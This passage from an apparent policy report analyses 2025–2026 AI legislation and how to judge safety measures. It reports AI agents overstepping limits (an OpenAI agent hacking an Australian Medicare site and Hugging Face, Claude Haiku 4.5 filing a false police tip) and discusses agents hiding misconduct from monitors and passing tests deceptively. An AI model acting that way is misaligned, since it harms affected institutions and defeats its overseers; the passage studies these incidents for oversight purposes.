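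The European Union weakened its AI rules after adopting them. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

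The EU may have chosen delay because of pressure from companies or because the technical standards were late, and there is evidence for both explanations. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives publicly asked for a two-year delay. The European Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay in November. The organizations writing the standards had also fallen behind, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. A drafter can avoid giving opponents this argument by writing the basic duty so that it makes sense without the standards.

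The postponement did not cover the separate duties for general-purpose models, including the duties on loss of control. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. Even while easing the burden on business, lawmakers agreed to a new ban when the victims were easy to picture.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that a national law or order overrides state laws. Companies want it because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. Many supporters of regulation fear it because Congress could cancel the state laws and put nothing comparable in their place.

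The most sweeping attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter moratorium with exceptions for laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew from the deal. On July 1, the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1.

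Republican leaders tried again that November, hoping to attach the measure to the yearly defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left it out. In an order signed on December 11, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

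The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, has contested each federal move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state AI laws. This view is well supported for presidents, who cannot cancel a state law by order. It is less certain for agencies, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. Trump's order can make state laws more expensive to defend, but abolishing them would probably take an act of Congress.

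In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would codify existing federal programs and suspend state laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The suspension would apply to state laws on AI development, and in return the leading developers would be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. At least one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

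Three years is a long time in this field. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of

3^3 = 27

during the suspension. A state could not adjust its own threshold in that time, so the protection would depend on how often Congress or a federal agency updated the national one.

Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which increase with a developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors said uniform national standards would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill has not become law.

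A federal law can override state laws in several ways. It can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or set a maximum that states may not exceed. It can also displace only the state duties it replaces, so that a federal rule on audits would leave a state's whistleblower protections in place. The word "preemption" can refer to any of these, so anyone judging a bill has to read its preemption clause.

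### Congress in the autumn of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Congress had only a few weeks before its members left to campaign, despite pleas to Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session. On September 15, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action before the elections as essentially gone.

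Senators tried to save time by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. Because a single senator can block it, it works better for minor bills than for disputed ones. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act in mid-September and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

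On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Trump's June order only encourages early access, for 30 days. Under Warner's bill, developers would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

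Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned about the race with China, and did not want Congress to legislate hastily or behind closed doors.

The last of these reasons has some force. Roll Call described the bill as not yet numbered when Warner asked the Senate to pass it, so few senators can have studied it. Warner replied that he had pared it down as far as possible and that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Members who agree on that may still disagree about who should hold the power. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills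 the same week, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. The AI bill could still pass after Cruz's objection, but Warner would need a committee or the Senate's leaders to give it time, and in practice probably 60 votes to end debate.

Cruz was working on his own bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had called it the most likely vehicle for action that year, but the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. The talks had stopped by the morning of Warner's attempt. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January.

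That same day Johnson had lunch at the White House with Trump and the heads of the technology companies. He promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation, and praised the companies' own statement of principles, the White House Accord. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock offerings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Hawley broke with his party's leaders and called for mandatory testing before release.

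### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will control them from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Smith also notes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, but Bernie Sanders told CNN that it had been a major issue all over the country. Both can be right, since candidates may have talked about AI often while voters cared more about prices, as pre-election polls suggested.

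Even with a majority, Democrats will need Republican votes to end debate on an AI bill in the Senate and, if Trump vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Cruz has said that a federal standard must address state laws, so a bill that both parties can accept will most likely include some form of preemption. Democrats who rejected preemption in exchange for federal protection in June will have to decide how much protection would make it worthwhile.

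In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran were starting a House caucus on AI safety. A caucus has no legal power, but members from both parties can use it to agree on a bill's text before their leaders take sides. Several AI bills were still in committee.

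Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint congressional committee on AI, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. One committee with expert staff could keep AI bills from getting lost among several. But it could also come to promote the industry it oversees. The atomic energy committee had unusual power over nuclear policy and became one of the nuclear industry's strongest promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

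### What moved the outcomes

The best evidence that incidents and warnings matter comes from the Cruz-Klobuchar talks. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people with knowledge of the negotiations, Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill. The sources were anonymous, and negotiators may like to present their work as a response to the news. But the talks broke down within three weeks, so the resignation did not produce a law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed in a year without any comparable incident. A shock seems to put a subject on the agenda faster than it settles disputes about who should have power or what happens to the states.

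The effect of company support is harder to judge. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported an intense industry lobbying campaign against SB 1047 and observed that the bill would have become a national standard in practice. This supports the common view that the companies caused the veto, though no document shows Newsom changing his mind because of a company. A governor worried about his state's economy might have made the same decision without any lobbying.

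In September 2026 companies asked for more regulation and did not get it. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest corporate supporter of the Senate talks. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, even Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which had taken no position on SB 1047, now supported independent safety evaluators. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. Companies' opposition may therefore do more to stop a bill than their support does to pass one. A skeptic could reply that executives can safely ask for a law in public when they expect Congress to refuse. Only records of what their lobbyists said in private would show whether that happened here.

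Campaign money has grown quickly on both sides. In August 2025, investors and executives including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

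These sums show what donors want, but not whether the spending worked. Leading the Future targeted Bores in November 2025, and Hochul signed his bill the next month. She had weakened it, but the group's spending may not explain that, since she was not its target and the companies were also lobbying her directly. The more plausible effect, though this is conjecture, is that some legislators who were never attacked decided not to sponsor a bill because they feared they would be. A researcher could test this by comparing how members from competitive and safe districts acted before and after the money arrived. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, thinks the answer is obvious, and wrote that he doesn't believe Congress "will ever bite the hand that feeds it".

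Donors also look ahead to the next Congress. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI executives were already bracing for a Democratic Congress days after signing the accord with Trump. A company that expects stricter lawmakers next year has a reason to accept a moderate bill this year, although this incentive produced no results before December.

Party explains a good deal in Washington, where Trump opposed regulation and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. It explains less in the states. Democrats wrote, opposed and vetoed California's SB 1047, and nearly every Republican senator voted to protect state AI laws in 2025. Both states with frontier safety laws had Democratic governors and legislatures, but California also had them when SB 1047 failed. The two states are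 also not independent cases, because New York copied much of its text from California.

Public support helped SB 1047 less than its supporters hoped. Wiener's California Senate press release cited repeated polls showing overwhelming support for the bill, but Newsom could still veto it because few voters were likely to choose a governor based on that issue. After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on legislation, and credited the bill with starting a national movement. Wiener later introduced SB 53, which is stronger evidence of continued legislative work than of a national movement.

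Alliances with groups worried about children or jobs have a clearer record, at least in blocking proposals. Blackburn said she abandoned her deal with Cruz to protect children and musicians, and the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws collapsed within a day. Unions helped discredit the June 2026 draft. Such groups have been less able to get a frontier safety bill enacted. SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it twelve days after signing two bills the union wanted for its own members, which limit the use of AI copies of performers. Actors could say exactly what they stood to lose, and the companies training frontier models had little reason to oppose those two bills.

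## Judging whether an adopted measure works

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. Judging whether such a law works requires finding out whether companies comply, whether they act differently because of it, and whether the danger is smaller as a result. Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the next. Anthropic published a safety framework more than two years before California required one, so it could comply with that part of the law without changing much. A company could also hire auditors and write longer reports because of the law, and still lose control of a model.

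Researchers can check whether companies keep many of their visible promises, but they can seldom tell what a company would have done without a rule, and they have almost no way to measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

### What experts expected to work

Before most of these measures existed, researchers could only ask specialists for their opinions. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from the spring of 2023 on 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded, about half of them from AI companies. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit their models, restrict how people use them, and have testers attack them to find flaws (red-teaming). Support averaged 85 percent across the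 50 practices.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was so high partly because they described the practices in general terms. Respondents also spent only about 15 seconds on each statement. They supported notifying others before deploying a powerful model less strongly. On a scale from −2 to 2, notifying a government averaged 0.9 and notifying other AI companies averaged 0.4, compared with 1.7 for reporting safety incidents. The survey was about what companies should do, so it can't show how much any practice would reduce risk.

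Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer by asking 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Between 70 and 86 percent agreed for risk assessments before release, and 62 to 87 percent for outside audits.

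The experts rated these measures assuming ideal conditions, in which the law required them, companies carried them out well, and competent regulators oversaw them. The four risks in the survey were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Loss of control was not included, so quoting the 91 percent in support of a rule about it goes beyond what the survey covered.

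### Scoring the promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each of the 16 had kept them. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

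OpenAI had the highest score, and its points add up as follows.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What OpenAI's documents did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 2 of 3 | A program to detect threats from insiders |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 of 4 | |
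| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | The model's limitations; its appropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Giving safety teams enough resources or authority |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 | |

Dividing 25 by 30 gives 83.3 percent. The 16 companies averaged 53 percent, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.

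Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting is worth seven points and protecting model weights only three. A company that did nothing to protect its weights could still score 90 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for protecting weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7 percent, so the average cannot exceed 20.8 percent.

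A missing point often means only that the researchers found no document. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Points can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and at first disagreed on nearly a quarter of the 480 decisions, mainly because the commitments were vague.

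The study therefore measures documented compliance, and does so fairly carefully. It supports the conclusion that drafters should specify what evidence would show that a company had kept a commitment. The summary of the White House Accord of September 2026 suggests that companies don't have to publish that evidence. If so, the accord repeats the fault of the 2023 commitments.

### Grading companies on safety

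The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader and relies more on judgment. Seven experts from universities and non-profits graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

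| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

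Anthropic's published grades for the six areas were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which average

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The institute got 2.66 because it averaged the exact scores, and it appears to round down when assigning letter grades. Small differences can therefore change a grade. OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but it missed the C+ by only 0.02 points. For someone concerned mainly about loss of control, the existential safety grade is more relevant than the total, of which it makes up only a sixth.

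The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they agreed. The institute also has to assume that companies' official statements are true. It has an interest in the results because it campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own statement calling for that prohibition, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but a neutral grader would probably have left them out.

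According to the Index, OpenAI led all nine companies in risk assessment. Sixteen days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. A C+ did not guarantee safety, and two incidents cannot prove the ranking wrong, since OpenAI may run more agents than its rivals or look harder for misbehavior. Still, a company can do more testing than any other and fail to contain the systems it tests.

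### Whether the rules changed what companies did

To learn whether a measure changed behavior, ideally a researcher would compare the companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't cover. Companies joined the 2023 commitments at different times, but comparing early and late signers is a weak substitute, because both groups had more than 15 months to act before they were scored. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies scored 69 percent on average and the next eight 45 percent. They suspect that the first group's business already suited the commitments better. If so, the first group scored higher because careful companies signed early, rather than because signing changed their behavior.

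The scores for sharing information with the government are more suggestive of an effect. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, examine their models. They signed those agreements in August 2024, a year after making the commitments, so their behavior had changed. The commitments may have encouraged this, though the companies had other reasons to want good relations with a new government body.

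SB 53 is harder to evaluate because researchers have no comparable group of American companies unaffected by it. Brookings points out that most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, so the law effectively sets a national standard. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but those laws apply to largely the same companies and so don't provide a separate group for comparison.

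Researchers can still compare each company's documents from before and after the law. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws had some effect. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safety commitments eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Competition and the threat of fines for broken promises are both possible explanations. A researcher could test them by counting the measurable promises in each version of a framework and checking when they disappeared.

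### Two incidents and the duty to report

Incidents are a tougher test than documents because they show what companies do when something goes wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, failed to get into one health agency's private data, then hacked into a website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

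| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 92 |

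If a law had required OpenAI to tell Australia within 15 days of discovery, the deadline in SB 53, the email would have been due by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI sent it. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, which takes effect in 2027, it would have been due 26 days before OpenAI sent it. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, so a duty to monitor agents while they run would be a bigger improvement. The government also lost more than a week after the email arrived. A reporting law should specify whom companies must notify, and the office they notify needs someone on duty who can recognize an emergency.

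No existing AI reporting law clearly covered the breach. SB 53 requires reports to California's emergency office, not to a foreign government, and it covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Even the theft of a model's weights is covered only if it causes death or injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Australia's data-breach law protects personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had taken any.

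*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state had already reached a similar conclusion about a more serious incident, the Hugging Face break-in, which it did not consider serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his stricter original bill. By August 25, OpenAI was also asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by then, but the company did not tell Australia for another two weeks.

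The other case involves Anthropic, which reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable" ("After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...", Fortune, October 2026). Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 probably did not require a report either.

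Both companies changed their practices afterward. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to Australian lawmakers and described new measures against rogue agents. These are among the year's clearest changes in behavior, and they followed embarrassing incidents that had not come to light through a reporting law.

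A rapid review in Australia made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider" it. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. The attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI may disprove these allegations, but the lawsuit could force it to hand over internal documents, which could provide evidence that SB 53's reporting rules did not.

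### How well safeguards hold up

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest review of the technical evidence. Its November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), concluded that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain and varies over time and from one use to another. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the full edition published in February 2026 found that safeguards are improving but people can still get around them, for instance by hiding instructions in text that a model reads. Models whose weights anyone can download are especially vulnerable.

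The experts behind the report therefore recommend combining several safeguards, according to IISD. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose that a company has three safeguards, each of which stops 90 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent

But if 5 percent of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three, the share is

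0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 percent

which is about 50 times as high. The 2026 edition describes a weakness of this kind, since a model that can tell a test from real use could pass several tests for the same bad reason. An auditor who reports that a company has three safeguards should also report whether one trick defeats them all.

These conclusions predate the summer's incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the resulting problem for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The team sees SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. That is a reasonable defense of a weak law, but only if the law collects the right evidence, and SB 53's reporting rules missed the most informative incident of the law's first year.

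The people qualified to assess these laws are also few and closely connected to those they assess. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert report that SB 53 follows, then co-wrote the Carnegie study of how to carry out the law, and now works at Anthropic. Another of the study's writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Both finished work on the study before changing jobs, and their expertise is useful in their new jobs, but an evaluation by people with no stake in the law would be more convincing.

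### Costs, open models and false reassurance

A measure that reduces risk may still cost more than it is worth. Much of the compliance cost is fixed, because a small company has to write the same kinds of documents as a large one. Suppose compliance takes ten people who each cost $300,000 a year, for a total of $3 million. That is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but 30 percent for one that takes in $10 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53's thresholds are meant to spare smaller companies this burden.

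*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, calls SB 53 a better first step than the bill Newsom vetoed because SB 53 leaves room for experiment, but adds that the law's value will depend on how the state carries it out. A fair assessment of costs would also count the time safety staff spend on paperwork instead of research, and any products that companies delay or abandon. Companies know these figures best but have a reason to exaggerate them, so a regulator could ask for time records from a sample of teams.

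A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, but the developer of an open model may never learn of an incident, because anyone can download the weights and run the model elsewhere. Scoring systems can also count openness as a failing. Meta, which had made its leading models free to download, got no points for protecting weights in the study of the White House commitments. One criterion in the AI Safety Index is whether companies stop users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do when the model is on someone else's computer. A drafter should count both this risk and the benefit that independent researchers can examine an open model without asking its maker.

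A weak law can also make people feel safer than they are. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protections to cover fewer people. An employee who has heard only that the law protects whistleblowers could speak up and lose their job before discovering that it doesn't cover them.

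The state also keeps companies' incident reports confidential, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the law does not give the public full visibility. People could therefore take the absence of public reports as a sign of safety. ARI has an interest in stressing such gaps because it campaigns for stricter rules, but Newsom made a similar point about the law he had signed, saying it "does a little, not enough".

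### Why nobody can count catastrophes

The obvious way to judge a safety law is to count the disasters before and after it. This works for car crashes, which happen every day, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose that a law cuts the yearly risk in half, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises from 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, to 0.995^10, or 95.1 percent. A quiet decade is therefore likely whether the law works or not. Someone who began with even odds that the law had halved the risk should, after ten quiet years, put the chance at

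95.1 / (95.1 + 90.4) ≈ 51 percent

Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that a measure works, and one such year under SB 53 is even weaker evidence. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout. This method cannot work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

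American nuclear regulators study events that could have damaged a reactor core and estimate how likely damage was once each event had begun. AI regulators could do the same with near misses such as the Medicare breach, by asking which safeguards failed, which held and what a more capable agent would have done. Their estimates would be much rougher, because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands frontier models.

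Regulators could also track signs that change quickly enough to measure.

| Sign | What would count as progress | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions per million agent runs | A falling rate in a random sample of runs | The agents may have learned to hide such actions |
| Time from an incident to its discovery | Weeks becoming hours | Companies may find only the easy cases quickly |
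| Share of planted violations that monitors catch | A rising share | Real violations may be harder to spot |
| Serious audit findings fixed on time | Nearly all of them | Auditors may report fewer serious findings |
| Releases that a company delayed or changed after a bad test | At least some, if tests find serious problems | A company may stage a delay it had already planned |
| Effort that skilled testers need to defeat a safeguard | Minutes becoming weeks | Someone may find a much easier method |

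The number of incidents means little without the number of agent runs. If incidents double while runs quadruple, the rate per run halves. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta from the summer of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but companies were also running more of them and looking harder for misbehavior.

Planted violations help to estimate how many incidents a company misses. Suppose that evaluators secretly add 100 harmless fake violations to a company's records and its monitors catch 90 of them. If the monitors also found 18 real violations in the same period, the true number is probably about

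18 / 0.9 = 20

so the company has missed about two. The estimate is too low if real violations are harder to notice than planted ones, which is likely when an agent is trying to avoid detection. Evaluators should therefore copy their fakes from the most deceptive behavior anyone has seen.

None of these signs measures the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and a company could improve on all of them while its models became more dangerous for some other reason. They are more useful for revealing failure. If monitors miss half of the planted violations, or a company takes two months to notice that its agent broke into a government website, a regulator can conclude that the measure isn't working without waiting for a catastrophe. California could begin collecting such figures soon, since its emergency office must publish its first yearly summary of incident reports in 2027. But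 a summary limited to incidents that meet SB 53's current definition may be empty.
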